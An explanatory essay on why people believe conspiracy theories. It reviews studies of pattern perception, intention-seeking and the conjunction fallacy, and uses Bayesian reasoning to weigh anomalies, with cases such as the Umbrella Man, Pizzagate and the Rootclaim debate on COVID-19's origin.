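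Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2024), in *Reasons to Believe*, put these questions in a wider context by combining 971 results from 279 studies, with 137,406 participants. Their search ended in July 2020. They sorted possible causes of conspiracy belief into three groups, and the average correlations were all small:

- .14 for epistemic motives, which concern knowledge and certainty
- .16 for existential motives, which concern safety and control
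- .16 for social motives, which concern people's image of themselves and their groups

The .14 figure is close to the .16 for dismissing chance, but it covers thinking styles and abilities such as relying on intuition, disliking uncertainty and reasoning poorly. It doesn't measure how strongly seeing patterns in noise predicts conspiracy belief.

For low personal control, the correlation was .04, too small to distinguish from zero, although it rose to a barely detectable .06 when low control was analyzed alone. Feeling powerless to influence politics and society was a better predictor, with a correlation classed as medium, which here means around .20. Seeing the world as dangerous was a better predictor still, at around .40. These results suggest that conspiracy belief has more to do with how people see their society than with how they feel about their own lives.

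The correlations in surveys do not establish whether the motives or the conspiracy beliefs come first. Someone who believes that a secret group runs the country has good reason to feel powerless and unsafe. Across all the motives, effects in experiments were about half the size of the survey correlations. The results also varied so much that Biddlestone and colleagues expected future studies of each of the three groups of motives to find effects ranging from negative to positive.

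### A shared bias and a difference between people

A correlation depends on differences between people, so it cannot reveal a cause that affects everyone equally. For example, nearly all adults can read, so reading ability may hardly predict who buys a tabloid newspaper, even though nobody would buy one to read without that ability. Similarly, if everyone found random clusters equally suspicious, the correlation between seeing patterns and believing conspiracy theories would be zero, but the shared bias could still explain why clusters of deaths attract attention.

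The weak correlations are therefore evidence that believers judge randomness much as other people do. People in general may still judge it badly, but showing that a shared bias produces conspiracy theories would require other evidence.

Some evidence suggests that the bias is widespread. In the second coin-toss study, the researchers told half the participants that the sequences were random. Those participants still rated them 3.32 on average, on a scale where 1 meant totally random, and the equivalent group in Salim's replication averaged 3.16. Scores varied a lot, so many people must have accepted what they were told. The students who judged strings of Xs and Os also show that people can rank sequences sensibly, though someone can do that and still expect too few streaks from a fair coin.

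Even the people running an experiment can see patterns in noise. Müller and Hartmann had a computer generate 125 pictures of pure noise, and participants mistook two of them for targets unusually often. The researchers looked at those two, agreed that both seemed to contain facial features, and removed them from the analysis. Finding a couple of pictures that resemble faces among 125 random ones is no more surprising than getting one symmetrical set in ten sets of coin tosses.

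*Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition*, an article in a Harvard journal on misinformation, warns that researchers who measure conspiracy belief tend to ask about claims that lack evidence. People who score high on such questions believe things that are probably false, which poor judgment could explain without any special attraction to conspiracies. The nine theories in the coin-toss studies did include one that many skeptics would accept, that the American government conceals a lot of information from the public. A better questionnaire would mix false theories with real conspiracies such as Watergate. If seeing patterns in noise predicted belief only in the false theories, the link would be a sign of poor judgment in general.

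These studies also measure who agrees with a theory, not who comes up with it. Most people who suspect a plot in Dallas heard about the Umbrella Man from someone who had studied the photographs. A strong tendency to see patterns might matter a great deal among the few people who search a record for anomalies, and hardly at all among the millions who later read what they found. A survey of the general public would then show a weak correlation even if the searchers were unusually prone to seeing patterns. To test this, researchers would need to give the coin-toss task to people who comb through assassination files and to similar people who spend as much time on a hobby such as genealogy.

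Coin tosses also differ from the suspicious details in Dallas, each of which someone might have intended. A person can judge a string of heads and tails correctly and still wonder why a man would open an umbrella on a sunny day. Other research has linked conspiracy belief to agency detection, the tendency to infer that someone intended an event, and to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone.

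## How an odd detail becomes evidence of a hidden plot

Someone who sees a pattern in coin tosses may conclude only that the coin is unfair. To get from an open umbrella to a conspiracy theory, a person must also assume that the man holding it meant something by it, that other people were involved, and that the umbrella was connected to the shots. Psychologists have looked for biases that would make people more likely to make each assumption.

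### Reading intention into events

Many suspicious details involve actions that could be deliberate or accidental. For example, the FBI documents that McVeigh's lawyers did not get in time could have been hidden or misfiled. The psychologist Evelyn Rosset proposed that people at first take every action as deliberate and correct themselves only if they have the time and attention, a tendency called the intentionality bias. In her experiments, people took longer to judge an action accidental than deliberate. Other researchers found that people see more intention when rushed or drunk, but one attempt to repeat Rosset's experiments failed.

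In *Intention Seekers* (2015), Brotherton and French tested whether people who see more intention in ambiguous actions also believe more conspiracy theories. They gave 102 psychology students twelve ambiguous sentences, such as "She kicked the dog." The students described what they imagined, then marked each action as deliberate or accidental. Some answers were hard to interpret, such as that of a student who pictured a man with a petrol can laughing maniacally outside a burning building but marked the fire as an accident. The researchers kept the results of 86 students, who marked about 7.5 of the twelve actions as deliberate on average. Students who marked more actions as deliberate agreed somewhat more with general conspiracy statements, such as that someone is suppressing new technology (a correlation of .22).

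In a further study of 86 people, Brotherton and French reported that seeing purpose again predicted conspiracy belief. This support is weaker than it first appears, because they had adjusted for anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to animals and objects. Without that adjustment, their figures imply a correlation of only about .13, which could easily be chance in a group that small.

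Anthropomorphism predicted belief in conspiracy theories much better, with a correlation of .39 in one study and about .60 in the other. Participants rated, for instance, how much a television set experiences emotions. Those who said it does may be open to unusual ideas in general, or may just give high ratings to everything. They were no more likely than others to think that someone had kicked the dog on purpose, so the intentionality bias cannot explain why they believe more conspiracy theories.

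Agency detection is broader than the intentionality bias because it includes inferring that someone was behind an event that may have had no actor. Douglas, Sutton and colleagues (2016) predicted in *Someone is pulling the strings* that people who infer agency too readily would believe more conspiracy theories, and that this tendency would help explain why belief varies with education. A later review, *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka, 2017), cites their work as evidence that agency detection is linked to conspiracy belief. *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, an article on delusions and conspiracy theories, treats this link as better established than the one between conspiracy belief and the intentionality bias. Neither correlation shows whether the tendency or the belief comes first.

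### Large events and large causes

A person acting alone can have intentions too, so suspecting a plot also requires a reason to think that several people were involved. One possible reason is the expectation that large events have large causes, often called proportionality bias. A plot inside the government may seem a more fitting cause of a president's death than a 24-year-old with a mail-order rifle.

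In 1979 the psychologists Clark McCauley and Susan Jacques reported that people are more likely to suspect a conspiracy when an assassin succeeds than when the attempt fails. This could be reasonable if assassins with accomplices succeed more often than those who work alone. Suppose that a fifth of would-be assassins have accomplices, and that half of this group succeed, compared with a quarter of those who work alone. A third of successful assassins would then have accomplices, but only a seventh of unsuccessful ones.

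In *Consequence-Cause Matching*, LeBoeuf and Norton (2010) avoided this problem by changing only what happened after a successful assassination. They had 74 students read about the killing of the president of a small, peaceful country. A British newspaper criticized the dead leader, which set off terrorist attacks on Britain. In one version, the British prime minister responded aggressively and started a world war. In the other, he responded peacefully and the attacks stopped. The students then chose between a lone gunman and a conspiracy involving the president's own government. A conspiracy was chosen by 76 percent when war followed and 54 percent when it did not, a difference of about eight people if the groups were equal in size.

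Another experiment tested this with Kennedy's assassination, using 224 people. Of those who read that his death had prolonged the Vietnam War and led to 40,000 more American deaths, 75 percent favored a conspiracy, compared with 64 percent of those who read that it had made no difference to the war. This is a less convincing test, because anyone who wanted a longer war would have had a motive to kill him, as Oliver Stone's film argues. Nobody could have planned the fictional world war in the other experiment, since it depended on how a foreign prime minister reacted to riots over a newspaper article.

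The effect also appeared in settings with no plot. Students were more likely to blame a computer crash on a worldwide virus rather than a faulty fan if the crash had made the computer's owner lose a job (73 versus 56 percent). When a disease had killed most of the animals in a zoo, 36 percent thought it had come from a bear rather than a rabbit, compared with 20 percent when most survived.

All these results, and those of a fifth experiment, were close to the usual cutoff for significance. Chance alone would produce differences this large between about 3 and 5.5 percent of the time. Even if the effect is real, a single experiment would produce a result that close to the cutoff only about one time in eight at best, so five in a row is surprising. Unreported experiments or flexible analysis could explain the run. Luck could too, especially since people notice this kind of pattern only after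 seeing the results. The effect may be real but smaller than these figures suggest. It also cannot be the main reason the students suspected a conspiracy, because most of them chose one even when the assassination had few consequences.

### Why a joint story cannot be more probable than its parts

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and had demonstrated against nuclear power. Depending on the version of the problem, between 50 and 90 percent of people judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The mistake is known as the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how well each description fitted Linda instead of how probable it was.

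In *Belief in Conspiracy Theories and Susceptibility to the Conjunction Fallacy*, Brotherton and French (2014) wrote similar problems that hinted at a conspiracy. In one, Patrick works for a drug company and discovers that one of its products is linked to heart disease. Participants estimated the chance that a computer failure destroys his data, the chance that he is taken off the project, and the chance that both happen.

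If 10 of 100 people in Patrick's position lose their data and 20 are taken off the project, at most 10 can have both happen to them. We would expect only 2 if the events are unrelated. A company that destroyed the data of people it removed could raise that number to 10, but no higher. Someone who thinks a cover-up is likely should therefore also raise their estimates for the separate events.

In the first study, 91 members of the public in London answered 24 such problems. Eight hinted at a conspiracy, eight at something paranormal, and eight were neutral. One neutral problem was about the chances of a warm summer's day and of people sitting in a pub's beer garden. People made 8.2 errors on average, with an average of 9.7 among the half who believed more conspiracy theories and 6.6 among the other half. The correlation between errors and belief was .37 in this study and .29 in a second study,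 which had 95 students and no paranormal problems.

Believers also made more errors about the beer garden and other neutral subjects, so finding cover-ups plausible doesn't fully explain the link. Brotherton and French suggested that people who readily connect separate events find conspiracy theories more natural. They gave the Umbrella Man as an example, since the theory treats the umbrella as a signal and the gunshots as the response.

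Dagnall, Denovan and colleagues, in *Statistical Bias and Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories*, found a weaker link between conjunction errors and conspiracy belief among 246 people, most of them undergraduates. Correlations ranged from about .15 to .26, depending on the type of problem and the measure of belief. Judgments of randomness had no significant link with conspiracy belief in the same group, although the researchers measured them with only five questions. This fits the idea that connecting events into a story matters more than misjudging coin tosses, but all the correlations were small.

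These studies do not show whether conjunction errors lead people to believe conspiracy theories or the reverse, and neither could a later study of coronavirus theories, according to PsyPost's *Conspiracy theorists and religious people are more likely to commit a conjunction* (2021).

### Why a joined-up explanation is attractive

It is often sensible to prefer an explanation that connects several facts. Doctors do this when they attribute a fever and a rash to one disease. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, tried to work out when this preference goes wrong. They started from Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of an explanation after seeing the evidence is proportional to its prior probability (how probable it was beforehand) multiplied by how probable it makes the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and they divided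 the sum into separate "explanatory values." For an explanation E and facts x₁ to xₙ, two of these depend on the evidence:

- Descriptiveness, or log p(x₁|E) + … + log p(xₙ|E), is how well the explanation predicts each fact separately.
- Co-explanation, or log p(x₁, …, xₙ|E) minus descriptiveness, is how much better it predicts the facts together than it would if they were unrelated.

The remaining values are simplicity, power and unification, which belong to the prior. Simplicity is the most familiar, and one way to measure it is to count the hidden causes an explanation needs. Power is the descriptiveness we would expect from an explanation if it were true, and unification is the co-explanation we would expect. Background knowledge, such as how far to trust an institution, also affects the prior.

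Suppose Patrick has lost his data and been taken off the project. The probabilities in this table are invented and assume that a company covering something up does either both things or neither.

| | No cover-up | Cover-up |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that his data are lost | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that he is taken off the project | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of both if they were unrelated (descriptiveness) | 2% | 16% |
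| Actual chance of both | 2% | 40% |
| Actual chance divided by the unrelated chance (co-explanation) | 1 | 2.5 |

The cover-up does 8 times better on descriptiveness and 2.5 times better on co-explanation, so it makes the evidence 20 times as probable. If one such project in 200 involves a cover-up, the probability that this one does is about 9 percent. Someone who gave co-explanation four times its proper weight, multiplying by 2.5 four times instead of once, would put the probability at about 61 percent. Someone who weighted co-explanation correctly but treated both explanations as equally likely beforehand would put it at 95 percent.

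Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that many conspiracy theories do unusually well on descriptiveness, because they account for odd details that the official account makes improbable, and on co-explanation, because they connect facts that otherwise seem unrelated. They also unify, because the plotters' meetings and motives could explain almost anything. Overvaluing co-explanation may also cause the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, since making her a feminist connects her politics and her past.

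Conspiracy theories are usually less simple than they sound, because believers have to add to the plot when they meet contrary evidence or ask why nobody has exposed it. If the Umbrella Man was signaling, then a gunman needed a signal, someone recruited Witt, Witt lied to Congress, and everyone else involved kept quiet. If each of these claims has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41 percent. Connecting more of the known facts can make a theory more probable, and each extra assumption it needs makes it less probable, but both can make the story feel more complete.

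Wojtowicz and DeDeo's proposal is theoretical, and they did not measure how much weight believers give to each value. They also cite an experiment in which people preferred the explanation that covered less. When asked why a woman named Lois painted her nails in the shower, people tended to say that she was afraid of spilling polish on an antique rug, not that she had obsessive-compulsive disorder, which would also predict many other habits.

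### The story networks of Pizzagate and Bridgegate

If false conspiracy theories depend on joining unrelated things, they might be recognizable by how their stories fit together. Tangherlini, Shahsavari and colleagues (2020) explored this idea in *An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory narrative* by comparing a false theory with a real plot.

Pizzagate began in November 2016, after WikiLeaks published the hacked emails of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Some readers decided that ordinary messages were coded references to a child sex trafficking ring in the basement of Comet Ping Pong, a Washington pizzeria. There was no such ring. That December, a man who had come to investigate fired a rifle inside the restaurant.

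In the Bridgegate scandal of September 2013, allies of New Jersey's governor, Chris Christie, closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge and said they were doing a traffic study. The closures caused a week of traffic jams in Fort Lee, whose mayor had refused to endorse Christie for reelection. In May 2020 the Supreme Court overturned two participants' fraud convictions because the scheme had not aimed to obtain money or property, but the justices did not doubt that officials had lied about the closures.

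Tangherlini and colleagues used software to extract people, places and things from 17,498 forum posts about Pizzagate and 385 news reports about Bridgegate. They linked any two that a sentence connected, such as Podesta and the restaurant he supposedly used. This gave them a network for each story, and the networks differed in three main ways:

- The Pizzagate network joined four subjects: Democratic politics, Podesta and his brother, casual dining, and child trafficking and satanism. The Bridgegate network stayed within New Jersey politics.
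- When the researchers removed the links that came from WikiLeaks, the Pizzagate network fell into separate pieces. Removing Bridget Anne Kelly, a central figure in Bridgegate, did not break up that network.
- The whole cast of Pizzagate appeared within about a month, whereas new people were still turning up in Bridgegate almost six years after the lane closures.

The difference in how the networks held together may have little to do with whether the stories are true. Tangherlini and colleagues point out that New Jersey politicians would still be connected if the plot had never happened, because they work with one another. An invented story about the same politicians would therefore hold together just as well.

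The difference in timing is even harder to interpret. The researchers chose Pizzagate partly because its cast had stopped growing, so its stability was not an independent finding. They also compared forum posts with newspaper articles, and reporters covering years of court cases will keep introducing new names whatever the story is about.

People have been adding new suspects to theories about the Kennedy assassination for decades. But the Iran-Contra affair was a real plot that connected secret arms sales to Iran with the rebels in Nicaragua, so a theory can be true even if it joins subjects that few people would have thought to connect.

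Tangherlini and colleagues acknowledged that they could not generalize from two cases, though they hoped their methods might eventually help distinguish conspiracies from conspiracy theories. Any two stories differ in many ways, and with only one true case and one false one, each of those differences would separate true from false perfectly. A proper test would need dozens of true and false theories from similar sources, with the measurements chosen in advance. It would also need to use only what people knew early on, because investigators add evidence to the network of a real conspiracy after exposing it.

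### When people are right to infer intention

People often act on purpose, plan together and hide what they are doing. Brotherton and French note that people could not hold a conversation without constantly guessing what others intend, and in their conjunction paper they say that real conspiracies happen routinely. Drivers stuck in Fort Lee who suspected that someone had caused the jam deliberately were right, and the explanation given, a traffic study, was false.

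Calling a tendency to see intention a "bias" can therefore overstate the evidence. Thinking Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller is a mistake whatever the facts about her, but the woman who kicked the dog is imaginary, so there is no correct answer about whether she meant to. A student who marks ten of the twelve actions as deliberate sees more intention than one who marks five, but the test cannot show which of them would be right more often about real people. To find out, researchers would need descriptions of real events whose causes investigators had later established. They would also need accidents and deliberate acts in realistic proportions, because someone who always suspects a plot will do well on a list made up mostly of plots.

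How much evidence a suspicion needs also depends on what a person plans to do about it. Looking into the lane closures was worthwhile even if a plot was unlikely, because asking for the details of a traffic study takes little effort. Accusing someone of murder or child trafficking can do great harm if the accusation is wrong, so it requires much stronger evidence.

An action can be deliberate without being part of a plot. By Witt's account, the people who suspected him were right that he wanted Kennedy to see his umbrella, but wrong that it was a signal.

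## How much an unexplained detail should change a belief

Before Louie Witt testified, anyone who saw the open umbrella in the photographs had to decide how much it should raise their suspicion of a plot. Bayes' rule answers this most simply when we write probabilities as odds. A 20 percent chance of a plot, for example, is odds of 1 to 4: one chance of a plot for every four chances of no plot. The rule is then:

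odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if there was a plot, divided by its probability if there was not. A ratio above 1 makes a plot more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change anyone's mind, however strange it looks.

We can apply this to the umbrella with invented numbers. Suppose 500 people stood within view of photographers, and each had a 1 in 500 chance of doing something equally odd for an innocent reason. Without a plot, the chance that at least one of them would do so is 63 percent. Suppose also that one plot in ten would put a conspicuous signaler by the road. With a plot, the chance of an odd bystander rises only to 67 percent, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. Someone who had put the odds of a plot at 1 to 100 should move to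 about 1.06 to 100.

A believer could object that the evidence was an open umbrella, not just odd behavior. Suppose one sunny-day crowd in 100 contains an open umbrella, and one signaler in 20 would use one. The chance of seeing an umbrella is then 1 percent without a plot and about 1.5 percent with one, so the ratio is 1.5. The narrower description makes the evidence far less probable with or without a plot, but it strengthens the case for a plot only a little.

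### Ten anomalies among 10,000 details

People who argue from anomalies usually have more than one. Suppose each detail in a record looks odd 1 time in 1,000 if there was no plot and 1 time in 100 if there was. A single odd detail then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of a plot. Someone with ten odd details might multiply their ratios together and get a combined ratio of ten billion. That would move even a person who started at a million to one against a plot to 10,000 to one in favor.

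That calculation would be correct if the person had picked ten details before knowing anything about them and all ten had turned out to be odd. But suppose they searched 10,000 details to find the ten. The other 9,990 looked normal, which is also evidence. A detail has a 99.9 percent chance of looking normal without a plot and a 99 percent chance with one, so each normal detail multiplies the odds of a plot by about 0.991. One such detail barely changes the odds, but 9,990 together multiply them by about 5 × 10^−40, which far outweighs the factor of ten billion from the odd details.

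There is a shortcut for such calculations. The number of rare, independent events approximately follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. If we expect a anomalies with a plot and b without one, and we find k, then:

likelihood ratio = (a/b)^k × e^−(a−b)

Suppose we expect 100 anomalies with a plot and 10 without, and we find 10. The likelihood ratio of plot to no plot is 10^10 × e^−90, or about 8 × 10^−30, so the ten anomalies are overwhelming evidence against this plot.

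Most people who suspect a plot would not expect it to leave so many traces. If a plot would add only two anomalies to the ten we expect without one, finding ten gives a ratio of 0.84, which is nearly neutral. The table shows how the ratio depends on the plot's effect on the record, using the same baseline of ten.

| Anomalies expected with a plot | Ratio if we find 10 | Ratio if we find 15 | Fewest anomalies that would favor the plot |
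|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.84 | 2.1 | 11 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^−30 | 8 × 10^−25 | 40 |

The number of anomalies is weak evidence for or against a plot that would leave few traces. In the top row, finding fifteen anomalies would only double the odds of a plot, and finding just ten would barely reduce them.

The evidence therefore includes how someone searched for it. Ten unexplained details should raise our belief in a conspiracy if someone found them by checking ten details, but lower it if they checked 10,000. If a list of anomalies comes with no information about the search, as Oliver Stone's 140 weird details do, we can't work out its likelihood ratio.

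These calculations also assume that the details are independent, whether or not there was a plot. If all ten anomalies came from the same unreliable witness, they should count as roughly one anomaly and multiply the odds by 10 instead of ten billion. The normal details may not be independent either, so the tiny ratios in the bottom row are also too extreme for any real record.

### Whether a theory should explain everything

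Keeley thought that conspiracy theories owe much of their appeal to explaining the errant data along with everything else. He also described how people often notice that officials have ignored such data, decide that nobody could overlook it by accident, and conclude that the officials are hiding the truth.

His objection is that some of the available data are false, and a true theory should not fit false data. Suppose there are 100 independent reports, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong. The chance that all 100 are right is about 0.6 percent, so a theory that fits every report almost certainly explains something that never happened. For example, the theory that the ATF had been warned about the Oklahoma City bombing explained why none of the agency's employees were in the building, when in fact several were.

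Explaining an errant detail can also make a conspiracy theory less likely relative to the official account. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a witness would make a certain mistake. A believer says instead that an agent planted the false report, which would make it certain to appear. But if only 2 percent of such plots would have included planting it, the plot's odds against the official account fall to two-fifths of what they were before the report. Keeley worried mainly that believers who keep adding such explanations have to distrust more and more people.

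Scientists have nevertheless overturned theories by pursuing anomalies, as Keeley acknowledged. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and Urbain Le Verrier correctly inferred that an unseen planet, Neptune, was pulling on it. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but that planet did not exist. The oddity arose because Newton's theory of gravity was slightly wrong, and Einstein's theory accounted for it in 1915. In 2011, physicists in Italy measured particles called neutrinos apparently traveling faster than light, and eventually traced the result to a loose cable.

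Nobody could have told from these anomalies alone whether the cause was a hidden object, a bad theory or faulty equipment. But Newton's theory predicted precisely where each planet should be, so astronomers could tell when a deviation was too large to be an ordinary error. The official account of the Oklahoma City bombing does not predict whether McVeigh would give his real name at a motel.

Other philosophers have defended the use of errant data more directly. Lee Basham, quoted in Dentith's *In defence of conspiracy theories* (2012), argues that scientists often choose the more complete theory, and that conspiracy theories are more complete than official accounts. Dentith answers that this completeness can be an illusion, because some data are irrelevant. For example, an explanation of a president's assassination doesn't need to cover the color of her socks.

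Dentith agrees more with David Coady, who pointed out that official accounts also explain things their rivals do not. For example, some people in Auckland, New Zealand, believe there are hidden military tunnels inside an extinct volcano. Archaeologists surveyed the site and found no physical evidence of tunnels, but many witnesses say they have been inside them, so each side has data that the other must explain away.

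In a later paper, *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, Dentith argues that there is nothing wrong in principle with how conspiracy theorists use evidence. Contradictory data can be a good reason to reject an official account. After Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died in 2017, the North Korean government said he had suffered a heart attack. Investigators found that the nerve agent VX had killed him. Traces of VX are so improbable after a natural death that this one detail deserves far more weight than a hundred bystanders who seem odd.

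Dentith also defends selecting evidence on the grounds that historians and scientists do it all the time. This defense is weaker, because it matters how they select. A historian who selects every document about a meeting, including the dull ones, can compare how well two theories explain them. Someone who selects documents because they look odd leaves out the ordinary details that would have counted against a plot. Dentith is right that this mistake isn't peculiar to conspiracy theorists, since historians can make it too.

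### Rejecting an account because the evidence is improbable

The philosopher Keith Harris argued in *What's Epistemically Wrong with Conspiracy Theorising?* (2018) that people often reject official accounts because of another error, which resembles a valid form of argument called modus tollens. In modus tollens, if a theory implies that we will not see something, and we do see it, then the theory is false. People using the invalid, probabilistic version conclude that the official account is probably false because they see something that would be unlikely if it were true.

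In a fair lottery, a particular ticket has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of winning. If it wins, we can't conclude from those odds alone that someone probably rigged the drawing, because the same reasoning would apply to every winner. The win is evidence of rigging only if rigging would have made this result more likely. If we have no idea whom a cheat would favor, a rigged drawing is no more likely than a fair one to pick this ticket, and the likelihood ratio is 1. If the winner is the brother of the man who runs the machine, a rigged drawing might have had a 1 in 100 chance of picking him, and the ratio is 100,000.

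The exact details of an event are extremely improbable under any explanation, because so many other things could have happened. Even if Stone had shown that a lone killer would leave a record like that of the Kennedy assassination only once in a million times, he would still have needed to show that a plot would do so more often.

### The Rootclaim debate on the origin of COVID-19

People who know all this can still disagree enormously about the same evidence. The virus that causes COVID-19 was first noticed in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. One explanation is zoonosis, meaning that it passed to people from animals, probably ones sold at the Huanan Seafood Market. Another is that it escaped from a laboratory, usually thought to be the Wuhan Institute of Virology. A leak would probably have been an accident, but hiding it would have required a conspiracy.

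Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that uses Bayes' rule to settle disputed questions. Rootclaim had concluded that COVID more likely came from a lab leak, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, accepted. Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes the fifteen-hour debate that followed. The two judges had scientific training, and each spent about a hundred hours on the case. Both decided in favor of Miller, who argued for zoonosis.

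The debaters, the judges and two people who followed the debate all put numbers on the evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* gives the six results as powers of ten, which convert to these odds:

| Person | Role | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Miller | Debater | 5 × 10^20 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Eric Stansifer | Judge | 1,300 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Will van Treuren | Judge | 300 to 1 for zoonosis |
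| Daniel Filan | Viewer | 25 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Scott Alexander | Viewer | 16 to 1 for zoonosis |
| Saar Wilf | Debater | 500 to 1 for a lab leak |

The estimates span 23 orders of magnitude, mostly because they include numbers that Miller did not mean seriously. Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to one for a lab leak to illustrate what happens without any allowance for human error, and Miller replied with absurd numbers of his own. Alexander later apologized for presenting them as if Miller had believed them. Without Miller, the estimates still span almost six orders of magnitude. Even the four people who were not debating differed by a factor of about 80.

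Much of the disagreement concerned the early cases at the Huanan market. The first five confirmed patients were vendors there, and half of the first 40 had some connection to it. Miller argued that a leaked virus could have surfaced anywhere in the city, and that only about 1 in 10,000 residents worked at the market. He therefore treated the market cases as 10,000-to-1 evidence for zoonosis.

Wilf replied that this was only half of a likelihood ratio, which also requires the chance that a natural outbreak would start at that market. He put that chance below 3 percent. He thought an outbreak caused by a leak had at least a 1 percent chance of starting there, because the market was crowded and later outbreaks in China had often started in similar markets. On those figures, the market cases favor zoonosis by at most 3 to 1. Miller answered that infected frozen goods had caused the later outbreaks,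 so they didn't help predict where a leak would appear.

The dispute is over the reference class: whether to treat the market as one of thousands of workplaces or as one of a few large, busy seafood markets. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them can't be settled by arithmetic. Alexander began with Miller's factor of 10,000 and cut it to 500 after corresponding with Wilf. He divided by four because animals could also have infected people elsewhere in Wuhan, and by five partly because Wilf was so sure that Alexander was wrong.

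Wilf also objected to any ratio as high as 10,000, because the chance of error limits how strong evidence can be. He gave the example of a DNA test that would match an innocent person only once in a billion times. If laboratories mix up samples once in a thousand cases, a match can't be much better than thousand-to-one evidence. This is a good point, but people can allow too much for error. Alexander imagined someone who lists a hundred things that might stop the sun from rising tomorrow and, to avoid overconfidence, gives each a 1 percent chance. That person would have to conclude that the sun probably won't rise.

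Wilf had reduced his own numbers to allow for such errors. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024), he complained that the judges had compared his cautious figures with Miller's extreme ones and roughly averaged the two when they could not decide. The judges said they had relied mainly on ordinary reasoning. Stansifer doubted that the calculation was an appropriate method, and van Treuren thought such calculations made people's judgments easier to see but no more objective.

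*Which coincidences are independent?* The lab-leak side's best biological evidence was the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the virus's spike protein. A human enzyme can cut the protein there, which helps the virus infect the airways. No other known virus in its immediate family has such a site. Before the pandemic, researchers from the Wuhan institute and American colleagues had proposed adding such sites to bat viruses. Miller replied that engineers would have been unlikely to choose this one. He put the chance that they would pick its unusual sequence at 1 in 10, and the chance that they would add an extra building block, proline, at 1 in 20.

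Multiplying these gives 1 in 200, which is correct only if the choices are unrelated. Researchers who wanted to test unusual sites might well have made both choices. If half of those who picked the sequence would also have added the proline, the combined chance would be 1 in 20.

Wilf noticed that strong evidence on both sides should make us suspicious of our own analysis. If the virus came from an animal, a 10,000-to-1 clue pointing to the laboratory would be a freak coincidence, and so would an equally strong clue pointing to the market if the virus leaked. Alexander thought searching could explain weaker coincidences, since someone who examines 50 features of a virus should expect to find about one 1-in-50 oddity. He would not discount the furin cleavage site this way, because people had already suspected the laboratory before anyone noticed it. But scientists were looking for anything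 unusual in the virus by then, so an oddity elsewhere in it might have seemed just as suspicious.

The debate also had plenty of the false data that Keeley warned about. Wilf cited reports of 92 possible cases from before the first known patient. A WHO-backed search of 76,253 records of fever and respiratory illness in Wuhan had identified these patients because their symptoms were compatible with COVID-19, but doctors rejected all 92 cases after a closer review. Blood tests on 67 of the patients were negative, although their antibodies could have faded by then. A search through that many winter illnesses was bound to find some that resembled COVID-19. Data from the market were unreliable too. One analysis of its samples linked the virus most closely to a fish that cannot catch it, presumably because infected people had touched the tanks.

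Another attempt to use Bayes' rule reached the opposite conclusion from the judges. *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, multiplied four ratios to get odds of 14,900 to 1 in favor of a lab leak. One ratio, 12 to 1, came from the pattern of cases among the market's vendors. Miller had used the vendors as his strongest evidence for zoonosis.

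Bayes' rule cannot settle such a dispute when people have to guess the numbers that go into it. But using it did show where the two sides disagreed, which is harder to learn when each side only says it is sure. Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people in his method and see whether they independently reached similar odds. Unless they did, a precise figure such as 500 to 1 would depend more on who calculated it than on the evidence about the virus.

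### The scientific assessment of COVID-19's origin

Scientists who have reviewed the evidence mostly favor zoonosis, without claiming certainty. The most thorough review is SAGO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by 27 experts who advised the World Health Organization (WHO). In June, WHO (2025) announced the group's conclusion that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had reached people from bats, either directly or through another animal. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident (CIDRAP, *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*).

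Twenty-three of the original members repeated this view in Nature in February 2026. In *COVID's origins* (2026), they wrote that without more data, no one could be certain when, where or how the virus entered the human population. According to Novella in Science-Based Medicine, they noted that 60 percent of the early cases had a direct link to the Huanan market, and that several species there could have carried the virus. They found no evidence that experimental manipulation was a more likely source than natural mutation or recombination. But Chinese authorities cleared and sterilized the market on January 1, 2020, and nobody has found an infected animal from it.

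The pandemic's start in Wuhan is evidence for a lab leak if "evidence" means anything more likely to be seen after a leak than after a natural origin. By that definition, Novella's further claim that there is no evidence for a leak is too strong. Miller put the chance that a natural pandemic would start in Wuhan at about 3 percent, or perhaps as high as 10 percent, whereas a leak from the Wuhan institute would very probably start there. The location alone therefore favors a leak by a factor of roughly 10 to 30. Someone can accept this and still think a natural origin is much more likely, because leaks that start pandemics may be very rare and the market cases favor a natural origin.

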